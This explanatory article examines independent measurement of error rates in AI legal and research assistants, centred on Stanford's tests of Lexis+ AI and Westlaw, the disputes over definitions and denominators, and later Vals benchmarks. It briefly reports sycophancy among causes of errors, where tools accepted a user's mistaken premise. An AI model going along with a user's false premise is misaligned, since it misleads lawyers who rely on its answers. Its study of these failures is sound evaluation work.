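# Independent measurement of error rates in AI research and legal assistants

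## What are AI research and legal assistants, and what counts as an error?

AI research and legal assistants are programs that take a question or task in ordinary language and return a written answer, usually with references. Lawyers use them to find cases and draft briefs, and scientists use them to survey the literature. They run on large language models, which learn patterns from a vast body of text and write by predicting what comes next. These models write just as fluently when their statements are false, and the companies that sell the assistants often publish claims about how rarely they make false statements. In independent measurement, people whom the developer does not control check those claims by designing a test, grading the answers and publishing the result.

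Researchers usually report an error rate, the share of answers, claims or citations that graders judge wrong. A grader may be a person or another model. The rate depends on what the grader counts as wrong and what total the researcher divides by. Either choice can change the rate for the same tool by a factor of two or more.

The tools fall into four rough groups. General chatbots such as ChatGPT answer from what the model learned in training, often with a web search added. Legal research products connect a language model to a publisher's own database. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated this market in the United States. The best-known outside test, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), covered three of their products. Lexis+ AI, which LexisNexis introduced in October 2023, draws on the company's cases, codes, agency decisions and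 treatises. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research followed a month later and searches cases, statutes, regulations and Westlaw's editorial notes on them. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, has a much smaller library of how-to guides and articles by the company's attorney editors, so it doesn't cover many questions about case law.

Literature assistants do for scientific papers roughly what the legal products do for cases. The newest group are agents, which carry out many steps towards a given goal with little supervision. The catalogue of tests published alongside Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* includes FrontierPhysics, in which agents review the literature, run simulations and submit their results with a manuscript. Such a manuscript could have an error in a citation, a line of code or the conclusion, and a grader has to decide which of these to check.

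### Retrieval, then generation

Most legal products, and many literature assistants, use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component first picks a few documents from a large collection, either by matching keywords or by comparing numerical representations of meaning. The system then passes those documents and the user's question to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam. If a user asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a RAG system looks up the case and can read the date there, while a model working alone has to produce a year from its training.

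Retrieval can fail because text that resembles a question may not answer it. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal trials, the system relied on a source defining moral turpitude, an unrelated term that sounds similar. Retrieval is harder in law than in most fields because a passage can closely match the question but come from the wrong state, or from a decision that a higher court has since overruled.

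Generation can fail even when the model has the right document. *Hallucination* is the common name for false output of this sort, and *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) uses "intrinsic hallucination" for cases where a model misstates authoritative legal material it was given. In the Stanford-led tests, for example, Westlaw's tool said a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited only described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game.

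Sometimes both steps go wrong in one answer. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The system returned a real, obscure Virginia case by another judge, and its description implied that a third judge had written it.

How often each step causes errors varies by product. Magesh and colleagues attributed 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers at least partly to poor retrieval and 28% to faulty reasoning about the documents. For Westlaw, the figures were 20% and 61%. These attributions are informed guesses, because the researchers could see which documents each system had retrieved but not which passages reached the model, and one answer could have several causes.

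Researchers who build their own systems can swap components and measure the effect on errors. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight combinations of two search components and four language models. On questions about the GDPR, the European data protection law, 20.1% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim when it was paired with a keyword search called BM25. With E5, a search that compares meanings, the rate rose to 36.2%. For the older GPT-4, the rate fell from 30.9% with BM25 to 20.1% with E5. The error rate therefore depends on the pairing, so a buyer can't look it up for either component alone.

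### Grading a legal answer

To calculate an error rate from examples like these, Magesh and colleagues gave each answer up to two labels. The first label is "correct" if the answer is true and relevant, "incorrect" if it contains any factual inaccuracy, and "refusal" if the tool declines to answer or gives an irrelevant response. Correct answers get a second label for groundedness. A grounded answer cites valid, relevant authority for its key statements, a misgrounded answer cites a source that does not support them, and an ungrounded answer cites nothing.

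Their example question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court held in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) that it does.

| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Final category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case on police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
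| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Does not apply | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Does not apply | Incomplete |

In this scheme, a hallucination is therefore either a false statement or a false claim that a source supports a statement. The *Miranda* answer counts as a hallucination even though its conclusion is right. The scheme excludes the uncited answer on the grounds that it contains nothing false and only lacks something a lawyer needs.

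Under this scheme, one wrong detail makes a long answer incorrect, but an answer that deals with only half of the question still counts as correct. The scheme also uses "grounded" in a lawyer's sense. Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it sticks to the documents supplied, whatever those are. Here, an answer that faithfully summarises a case from the wrong jurisdiction is labelled misgrounded. The researchers concede that the line is not always sharp, because an overruled case may still give an attorney a useful place to start, but they counted such citations as misgrounded.

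### Narrower and wider definitions

The companies have tended to define hallucination more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told the legal technology site LawNext that "linked" means the user can open the reference through a hyperlink. A missing link means the company could not validate the citation. Pfeifer said the researchers had taken "a wider position" on hallucination, and that LexisNexis's own analysis showed a much lower rate. Under the narrower definition, the *Miranda* answer in the table would not count as a hallucination, because its link opens a real case. Magesh and colleagues objected that a tool that answered every query with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would then also be free of hallucinations.

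Thomson Reuters used the word "hallucination" in more than one way. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, told a LawNext podcast that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero", then explained that the company did not often see a made-up case name or statute. In a December 2023 press release, another executive defined hallucinations as plausible responses that are "completely false". Taken literally, that definition would not cover an answer with one false sentence and five true ones.

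Counting only fabricated citations, meaning references to sources that do not exist, is still useful because courts have punished lawyers for them and a checker can confirm them quickly. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. They marked a citation as hallucinated only if no such case existed or the name belonged to a different case. By that test, 6.57% of GPT-5.1's citations were hallucinated. The researchers call this a conservative lower bound, and their list of citation errors includes three types that the count leaves out: a wrong page reference, an altered quotation, and a real case that does not support the point. LexisNexis's slogan came with no such list, and a customer could easily have taken it as a promise about the answers themselves.

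*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test for legal agents, uses a finer list that sorts errors of legal substance into 19 kinds. These range from citing a nonexistent article of the Chinese Civil Code (Article 1300, when the code ends at 1260) to citing the correct statute and article but the wrong paragraph. Anyone who reports a single hallucination rate has to decide whether to count a wrong paragraph. Magesh and colleagues argue that subtle errors can be more dangerous because they are harder to spot, though how many of them survive into finished legal work is a separate question.

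*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the widest proposal so far. Under it, graders would check whether each consequential claim has "legal warrant". A claim is consequential if its truth could change what a user does, such as a claim about a deadline, a right, or a choice of court. It has warrant when its source exists, supports the claim, applies in the user's situation, is current on the relevant date, and carries the authority that the answer gives it. A claim that presents a dissenting opinion as binding law fails the last condition.

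Their main example is a user who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. An assistant could answer yes and cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), a real rule on appeal deadlines. But that paragraph of the rule covers ordinary civil cases, and the next one allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The wrong answer would pass a check that the citation exists and a check that the source is on topic.

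Magesh and colleagues' graders would presumably have marked this answer incorrect too. The two schemes differ more on refusals. Magesh and colleagues put every refusal in the "incomplete" category, while Taranukhin and Shwartz would grade separately whether the tool should have answered, narrowed its answer, asked for a missing fact, warned the user, corrected a false premise or declined. Under their scheme, a blanket refusal is a failure if the tool could safely have explained part of the procedure.

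The evidence for the proposal is thin so far. The pilot had six prompts with three answers each, and the researchers wrote all eighteen answers by hand. It shows that an answer can pass the usual checks and still lack warrant, but it doesn't give an error rate for any product. The method also takes a lot of expert time, which the researchers estimate at 125 to 250 hours for 250 prompts. They respond to the objection that lawyers often disagree about what the law is by proposing that graders record such disagreement under a separate label. They acknowledge that the case for warrant grading weakens if it rarely changes which systems score best.

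Changing the definition of an error did change the ranking of the systems that Das and colleagues tested. Their wide count includes claims that the evidence fails to support, while their strict count includes only claims that the evidence contradicts. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 with the E5 search had the second-highest wide rate of the eight systems, 36.2% of answers, but the lowest strict rate, 5.3%. The strict figures need some caution, however, because in five of the sixteen results the strict rate is higher than the wide one. That should be impossible if every contradicted claim also counts in the wide total.

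### Out of what total?

Suppose that a researcher puts 100 questions to a tool. It declines 60 of them, gets 20 right and gets 20 wrong. The error rate is then:

- 20% of all questions (20 out of 100);
- 50% of the answers it gave (20 out of 40);
- 25% of the questions it did not answer correctly (20 out of 80).

All three totals are legitimate. A firm can use the first to see how often a query will end in a wrong answer. The second is more useful to a lawyer who already has an answer and is deciding whether to trust it. The example is realistic, since Ask Practical Law AI left 62% of Magesh and colleagues' questions without a complete answer. They reported rates using both of the first two totals.

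The third total is less intuitive, but it lies behind some widely quoted figures. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses it in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields including law, health and software. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, the models faced 6,000 questions without search or other tools, under an instruction to answer only if confident. A grading model then labelled each answer correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The two main formulas are:

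Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The first formula excludes correct answers. Artificial Analysis uses the same definition for the current version of the test, v1.1, dividing incorrect answers by the total of incorrect, partial and unattempted ones. The resulting rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one, but not how often it lacks the right one.

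Readers misinterpret the hallucination rate. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defined it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. The same passage gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%, which cannot be shares of the same total because they add up to 142%. Under the correct definition, the model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 40% of all questions.

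The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, shows the same gap. Artificial Analysis lists it with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67 at its highest setting. The net score is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered incorrectly, so the model got about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is that 12% divided by the 21% it did not get right, or roughly 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a hallucination rate of 8%. This does not mean that the small model knows more law or medicine, because a model can reach a low rate by declining most of the questions it cannot answer, however many those are.

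Error rates that ignore refusals are misleading, so they should be reported alongside refusal rates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the extreme case of a model that always replies "I don't know" and so never makes an error. This model would score zero on the Omniscience Index, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

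### Longer answers, more errors

Answer length complicates the comparison further. Suppose each claim in an answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with ten claims then has an 18% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and an answer with twenty claims has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰). A grader who fails any answer containing an error will therefore record nearly twice the error rate for the longer answers, even though each claim is just as reliable.

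Real answers roughly fit this pattern. In the GDPR tests by Das and colleagues, GPT-5 with the keyword search averaged about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims were faulty, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one faulty claim. The simple formula predicts about 24%. The actual figure is lower partly because errors cluster, with half of the 30 faulty answers containing more than one. Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, wrote only six claims per answer when paired with the E5 search. Its claims were faulty three times as often, at 4.7%, but 21.5% of its answers contained an error, so a table of answer-level rates would show the two systems as nearly equal.

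The commercial products' answers also differ in length. In tests by Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and the researchers note that Westlaw's tool therefore had more chances to fail. The extra length does not excuse the errors, because the lawyer has to check every added sentence. Liu and colleagues similarly note that newer models put more citations in each document, so lawyers have more to verify even where the error rate per citation stays the same.

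Developers can report errors per claim or per response. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering models that are now old, put GPT-4o at 12.9% of claims incorrect and 20.6% of responses with at least one *major* incorrect claim. At nearly eight claims per response, the formula above would give about 66% of responses with an error of any size. Some of that difference may arise because errors cluster in the same responses, but a good part of it is probably because the 20.6% counts only major errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a response-level rate that includes any error, measured on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. OpenAI warns that this rate will be much higher than the rate in ordinary use. The two response-level rates should not be read as a trend, because they count different errors in different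 kinds of conversations.

### Who does the measuring

University researchers have done much of the outside testing in law. Commercial benchmark firms such as Artificial Analysis test general models, and librarians test the research tools their institutions buy. Broadcasters check chatbots' answers about the news, and public auditors examine the systems governments use. Some checks are much smaller. After the first Stanford results appeared, the chief knowledge services officer of one law firm asked another Thomson Reuters product a single disputed question and posted the answer on LinkedIn.

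Tests of AI legal tools vary in how independent they are. In the most independent ones, researchers write their own questions, obtain access without the vendor's help and publish whatever they find. In others, the vendor helps create the test. Artificial Analysis runs a legal agent benchmark on 120 private tasks from Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, and built the current version in collaboration with Harvey. The scoring is strict, since work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, but the tasks still come from a vendor. Thomson Reuters told LawNext that it wants benchmarks and definitions set "in partnership with those working in the industry". Vendors know things about their products and users that outsiders don't, but they also have an obvious interest in which errors count.

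Outsiders may be unable to reconstruct the error rate a developer reports for its own model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) used archived copies of the announcement to show that the figure fell to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% by the next day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the technical document released with the model did not state how many items the hallucination test contained.

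## What did Stanford's tests of Lexis and Westlaw find?

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters advertised their AI research tools as a remedy for hallucination, but neither published an error rate. Magesh and colleagues, a team from Stanford and Yale, tested the tools the following spring with 202 questions. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of them and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. The companies have since replaced the products tested, so lawyers can't use these rates to predict how the current tools perform. Both companies and a law firm's head of knowledge services objected to the results. The team addressed the most serious objection by running a second round of tests, but several others still stand.

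### What the companies had promised

The LexisNexis press release for Lexis+ AI promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". LawSites' *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) quoted a more cautious claim from the company, that the tool "minimizes the risk of invented content", and noted that journalists could not try it before release. Serena Wellen, a LexisNexis vice president, later acknowledged in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations* that the launch slogan had "raised some eyebrows", then strengthened it to "100% hallucination-free".

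Thomson Reuters made its claim about the system as a whole. In *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, an official said that the company avoided hallucinations by "relying on the trusted content within Westlaw" and adding checks. A few months later, Mike Dahn said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Thomson Reuters had paid $650 million for Casetext, a start-up whose technology went into the Westlaw tool. Casetext had told customers that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'".

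A single invented fact would disprove Casetext's claim, but "minimizes the risk" is harder to test because it could be true at almost any error rate. Magesh and colleagues found no clear evidence for any of the official statements they collected. Some improvement over ordinary chatbots was plausible, since earlier research had found that general models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. Magesh and colleagues tested whether retrieval had removed the problem, as the advertising suggested.

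### The test

The researchers wrote or adapted 162 of the questions and copied the other 40 from existing sets. The largest group, with 80 questions, covered general legal research. It included bar exam practice questions, requests to state a well-known rule such as the four factors of fair use, and questions about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another. Ten questions asked for the meaning of a standard legal doctrine, and ten more repeated them with an unrelated legal definition pasted in front.

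Another 70 questions had answers that depended on the place or date. Nineteen of these concerned circuit splits, where federal appeals courts disagree about the law, and eleven concerned points of law that a court had recently changed. A further 22 questions contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on a solar panel. The last 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion or the year of a decision.

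The team preregistered the full list of questions on March 22, 2024, putting it on public record before running it. This stops researchers from quietly dropping questions that a product answers well. The team reworded a few questions afterwards, but excluding those lowers the hallucination rates by only one to four percentage points.

The Stanford researchers pasted each question by hand into a new conversation because the vendors did not allow automated access. They ran the questions on Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI between March 22 and April 22, and on Westlaw's tool between May 23 and May 27. For comparison, they also ran them on OpenAI's GPT-4, without search or a legal database. They instructed GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, so it may have answered some questions it would otherwise have declined.

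One of three graders scored each answer by hand under the scheme described above. A fourth grader, who had not seen the scores, agreed on the final category for 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers. Any false statement made an answer incorrect, even one with no bearing on the question. Ten questions asked for a citation in the format of the *Bluebook*, the standard American citation manual, and an answer failed if it left out the year or court.

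### The results

The table gives the number of answers in each category, from the task-by-task counts in the 2025 journal article. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 34 of 165 (21%) |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 66 of 151 (44%) |
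| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 34 of 74 (46%) |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 87 of 185 (47%) |

(The article's running text gives 41% accuracy for Westlaw, and 19% accuracy and 62% incomplete answers for Ask Practical Law AI.)

Lexis+ AI did best on every measure except completeness, where GPT-4 gave fewer incomplete answers. With 202 questions, chance could move each hallucination rate by roughly five to seven points in either direction, which is too little to explain the difference between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw.

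Ask Practical Law AI ties with Lexis+ AI on overall hallucination rate (fourth column) but does no better than GPT-4 when only complete answers are counted (fifth column). Its overall rate was low because it left most questions without a complete answer. Westlaw's tool shows a milder version of the same effect. It hallucinated on ten percentage points fewer questions than GPT-4, but its complete answers were not significantly more trustworthy. It also gave fewer accurate answers than GPT-4, which had no legal database to search. That comparison is a little harsh on Westlaw, because its tool left 23 of the 30 factual recall questions incomplete, and few lawyers would buy it for questions like who wrote an opinion.

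The counts also show where the hallucinations fell:

| Question group | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research (80) | 16 | 27 | 11 | 34 |
| Place or date (70) | 13 | 29 | 18 | 34 |
| False premise (22) | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Factual recall (30) | 1 | 5 | 4 | 17 |

Questions with false premises caused surprisingly few errors. GPT-4 answered 20 of the 22 accurately, and Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool answered 16 each. The grading helped, since on these questions the researchers counted a reply as correct if the tool said it could find nothing on the topic. But some of the corrections were impressive. When a question assumed that a six-year time limit applied to certain whistleblower retaliation claims, Lexis+ AI explained the mistake and cited the amended statute.

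Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 9 of the 20 requests to state a well-known rule, while GPT-4 did so once and Lexis+ AI never did. Twenty questions are too few for a precise rate, but the result suggests that unusual questions alone don't explain Westlaw's score.

### How the answers went wrong

The table lists all the likely causes the researchers assigned to the hallucinated answers. The columns do not add up to 100% because an answer could have several causes.

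| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval: the search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority: wrong court, place or statute, or overruled | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error: the model misread or misused a source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy: the model accepted a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

In the answer about the fictional Judge Wilgarten, a search failure led to a false statement. The Virginia case that Lexis+ AI returned was *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 federal court order that only one later case outside its own litigation had cited. Magesh and colleagues think the search matched on surface features, since the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the word "judge" appears nine times in an order of about 900 words. The model then described an appeal from "Judge Ellis's decision", but Judge Brinkema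 had written the order. Because the case was real, a lawyer who checked only that it existed would not have found the error.

In the second example, Westlaw's tool named a relevant case but reversed its meaning. *Robers v. United States* (2014) concerned how much a defendant must repay after obtaining a mortgage by fraud. The law reduces that amount by the value of any part of the property that the victim gets back. The tool cited *Robers* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money. The Supreme Court had held that the property in question is what the bank lost, and that the collateral does not count. A working link would take a lawyer to the right opinion, but the lawyer would have to read it to find the error.

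The *Robers* error was one of several. The researchers list four Westlaw answers that gave the reverse of what a court had decided. Another answer wrongly stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. These are basic mistakes, though an experienced lawyer might quickly spot the Nebraska one.

Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled decision without citing the decision, which made the error harder to spot. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the text first, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. This would explain why the bad law stayed in the answer without its citation, but they could not see inside the system to confirm it.

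### The wrong product

The first version of the study contained no Westlaw results. Thomson Reuters had refused the team's three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI, the company's assistant for how-to guides. It scored 18% for accuracy in that version, against 65% for Lexis+ AI. Stanford HAI announced the study on May 23 in *AI on Trial* (2024). beSpacific's *AI on Trial*, a repost that preserves the early wording, introduced Thomson Reuters as "the parent company of Westlaw", so a reader could easily have concluded that the 18% score was for Westlaw's research tool.

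Greg Lambert, the chief knowledge services officer at the law firm Jackson Walker, objected on LinkedIn that the researchers should have used the actual legal research tool. His evidence was a single question, in which the researchers had asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. Ginsburg had joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI answered as if she had dissented and attributed the dissent to her views on international copyright. When Lambert put the question to Westlaw's tool, it correctly replied that she had not dissented. This showed that the choice of product could change an answer, but not how much it would change the error rate. The *Obergefell* question was also not part of the test, because the researchers had tried it before they fixed their list of questions and left it out of the results.

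LawNext's sharper criticism was that the first version twice quoted Dahn's "nearly zero" remark and contrasted it with the results, although Dahn had been talking about the Westlaw product that the team had not tested. The critics were right on this point, because results from Ask Practical Law AI could not refute a claim about another system with a different library.

Stanford's first defence was weak. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* quoted a spokesperson for the researchers, who said that the study had described AI-Assisted Research as "not yet generally available". But LawSites' *Major Thomson Reuters News* (2023) had reported six months earlier that all US customers of Westlaw Precision, the premium version of Westlaw, could use the tool immediately at no extra cost. The journal article more carefully says that law firms could buy the tool but that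 Thomson Reuters had not made it generally available for education and research.

The refusals are not in dispute. Daniel Ho, the Stanford law professor on the team, told LawNext that they illustrated the study's main point about the lack of transparency. The refusals explain why the Westlaw results were missing, but they did not make Ask Practical Law AI a fair substitute for Westlaw in a comparison with Lexis+ AI.

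Thomson Reuters told Artificial Lawyer, for its article *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research on primary law (cases, statutes and regulations). It also announced that the Stanford researchers could now test the Westlaw tool. According to the researchers' dates, they began testing it on the day of Stanford's announcement and finished four days later. Stanford updated the announcement on May 30, and the revised manuscript followed on June 3.

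The second version included the comparable Westlaw product that critics said the team had left out of the first. LawSites wrote that it "did not fare well". It was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, so the critics were right that the first version had understated what Thomson Reuters could offer, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

Part of the complaint about Ask Practical Law AI remains valid, because the journal article still includes the tool in the comparison. Its many incomplete answers are partly what a careful buyer would want from a tool with a narrow library. Its hallucinations are harder to excuse, since some concerned material in its library. One question asked whether a person under a domestic violence restraining order could be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court region that includes Texas. The tool answered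 yes, but the Practical Law article it cited explained that the Fifth Circuit had held the federal ban unconstitutional.

Lambert remained critical of the team after the second version. In 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools*, he wrote that Thomson Reuters had given no academic institution access, so the refusals did not single out Stanford. He also complained that the first version did not disclose the lack of access until page 9, and he suspected that the researchers had published early to pressure the company into granting it. The first complaint seems fair, given how much the missing product mattered. His suspicion is a guess, though the company did grant access only after publication.

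In a column for Law360, which LexisNexis owns, Steven Lerner quoted Lambert as saying that the study may have "put a stain" on academic testing of this kind. Ho replied in the same column that companies should supply evidence when they claim that their systems do not hallucinate. Lambert also criticized the vendors, telling Artificial Lawyer that they had over-promised and urging them to take the revised results seriously.

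### Can 42% and 90% both be right?

Dahn responded to the Westlaw results in a guest post for Thomson Reuters, saying that internal testing showed accuracy of approximately 90% "based on how our customers use it". The company tested hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn thought that Stanford's error rate might be higher because the study included types of question that the company "very rarely or never" saw. He also pointed to a notice on the product's homepage warning that it could occasionally produce inaccuracies. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* compared the 90% with Stanford's 42% and questioned how the two could be reconciled.

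The two figures probably measure different things, so they need not contradict each other. Stanford's 42% is the share of all questions that received a complete, correct and properly cited answer. Excluding incomplete answers raises Westlaw's accuracy to 56% (85 of 151), and counting every answer without a hallucination as accurate raises it to 67% (136 of 202). Dahn does not explain in the post how the company treated incomplete answers, but on the Stanford data this choice can account for at most 25 points of the 48-point gap.

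Strict grading could explain some of the remaining gap. Lambert pointed out that the Stanford graders gave no credit to an answer with five lines of reasoning and one factual error. Lawyers grading for usefulness might have passed it. The second version kept this rule, so his objection still applies. It is a reason to read the rate as the share of answers with any error, which may be much larger than the share that would mislead a careful lawyer.

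Customers may also ask easier questions, as Dahn suggested. But the most unusual questions in the Stanford set, those with false premises and those testing factual recall, do not explain the gap, because leaving them out raises Westlaw's hallucination rate from 33% to 37%. The nine failures on well-known rules also count against Dahn's explanation. It could still be correct if most customers' questions are simpler than the remaining ones or fall in areas where the tool is strong. Thomson Reuters could settle this by publishing a sample of its questions and grades.

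Magesh and colleagues' 42% figure is much better documented than Thomson Reuters's 90%. They described their questions and grading rules in detail and released data, holding back a random half of the set so that developers could not train on it. Thomson Reuters published its percentage without the questions, the definition of accuracy or the exact number of answers, so outsiders cannot dispute it item by item as they can the 42%.

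Even if the 90% accuracy figure is right, one inaccurate answer in ten is far from the "nearly zero" hallucinations advertised earlier, unless hallucination means only an invented case or statute, as Dahn's interview partly suggested. A lawyer who heard only that hallucinations were close to zero would have expected well over 90% of answers to be accurate.

### The LexisNexis reply

LexisNexis had less reason to object to the results because its product ranked first. Jeffrey Pfeifer of LexisNexis even cited them as evidence that Lexis+ AI outperformed its rivals. The company said it had found a lower hallucination rate, but Pfeifer gave no figure. LexisNexis could presumably have calculated one, since he said its legal experts had rated hundreds of thousands of answers to help tune the model.

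Pfeifer also objected that the researchers had never contacted the company. Contacting it might have helped them identify the version they were testing, but it would not have changed the answers the product gave them as ordinary users.

His point about definitions is stronger. The slogan covered only linked citations, so the 17% rate, which also counts false statements in the answers, does not disprove it. Magesh and colleagues accept that the tool did link to real legal documents, though they mention that a lawyer reported in 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025. But they do show that the literal promise is worth little, because the Wilgarten answer satisfied it.

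The objection about timing is the strongest of the four. LexisNexis released a second generation of its retrieval system in late April 2024, just after the team had finished its Lexis runs, and Pfeifer said that it addressed many of the problems. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not cover that release, so the 17% figure was already out of date when it first appeared. They did not test the new release or any later version for the journal article, which came out a year afterwards, and LexisNexis has since added a map of the relationships between cases to its retrieval system. Pfeifer offered no test to show how much better the newer product was. With the release, the company said that its promise was "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations, which still did not cover the accuracy of the answers.

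### What the rate was meant to measure

Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions on purpose, partly because lawyers most need research help where the law is unsettled, and partly to test the claim that retrieval had solved hallucination. A substantial hallucination rate across several kinds of question is enough to refute that claim. They say they did not try to give an unbiased estimate of how often the tools hallucinate in everyday legal work. For that, they would have needed to know what lawyers actually ask, and only the vendors had those records.

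Stanford's publicity was slower to distinguish benchmark queries from ordinary use. The repost on beSpacific is headlined "Legal Models Hallucinate in 1 out of 6 Queries", which sounds like a rate for ordinary use. The headline on Stanford HAI's page now reads "1 out of 6 (or More) Benchmarking Queries".

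## How have legal assistants scored in later tests?

Later tests have mostly used different questions, products and scoring methods, so few of their results can be compared directly with Stanford's. Two of these tests come from the *Vals Legal AI Report* (*VLAIR*), a series by Vals AI, an American company that tests AI systems. In the October 2025 edition, four AI products outscored lawyers at legal research, but the edition did not include the research tools that most lawyers use. For a 2026 paper, Stanford researchers retested Westlaw and Lexis tools on a narrower task, and both did badly.

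### The first Vals report

Vals AI published the first report in February 2025. It covered seven tasks: extracting data from documents, answering questions about them, summarising them, redlining (marking up contracts), analysing transcripts, building chronologies, and searching EDGAR, the US database of company filings. It tested Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI, Harvey Assistant and Vecflow's Oliver. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers, and each vendor chose which tasks to enter.

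A language model graded each answer against a list of required elements, and for most tasks the score was the share of elements that passed. Harvey had the best AI score on five of the six tasks it completed, including 94.8% on questions about documents, where a comparison group of lawyers scored 70.1%. The lawyers beat every product at redlining and EDGAR research.

These scores measure completeness as much as error. One question asked for any text about disclaimers of warranties, and the reference answer listed three clauses. Every product found at least one clause, but none found all three. They lost marks for this, although a partial list may contain nothing false.

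LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI, which would have been the fifth product, after Vals had written the report. The company said in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* that a major upgrade had made the results out of date. Vals had also planned to include legal research in the report, but moved it to a separate study.

### Four research tools against lawyers

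For the October report, Vals AI collected 200 questions on US law from law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith. The firms also wrote reference answers with the sources they expected. In July 2025, Vals tested four products, one each from the small legal AI companies Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, plus ChatGPT with web search. Vals did not show the vendors the questions beforehand.

The lawyers in the comparison came from one US firm and had experience doing research for clients. They had two weeks to answer the same questions and could use any resource except generative AI. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that they took an average of about 23 minutes per question.

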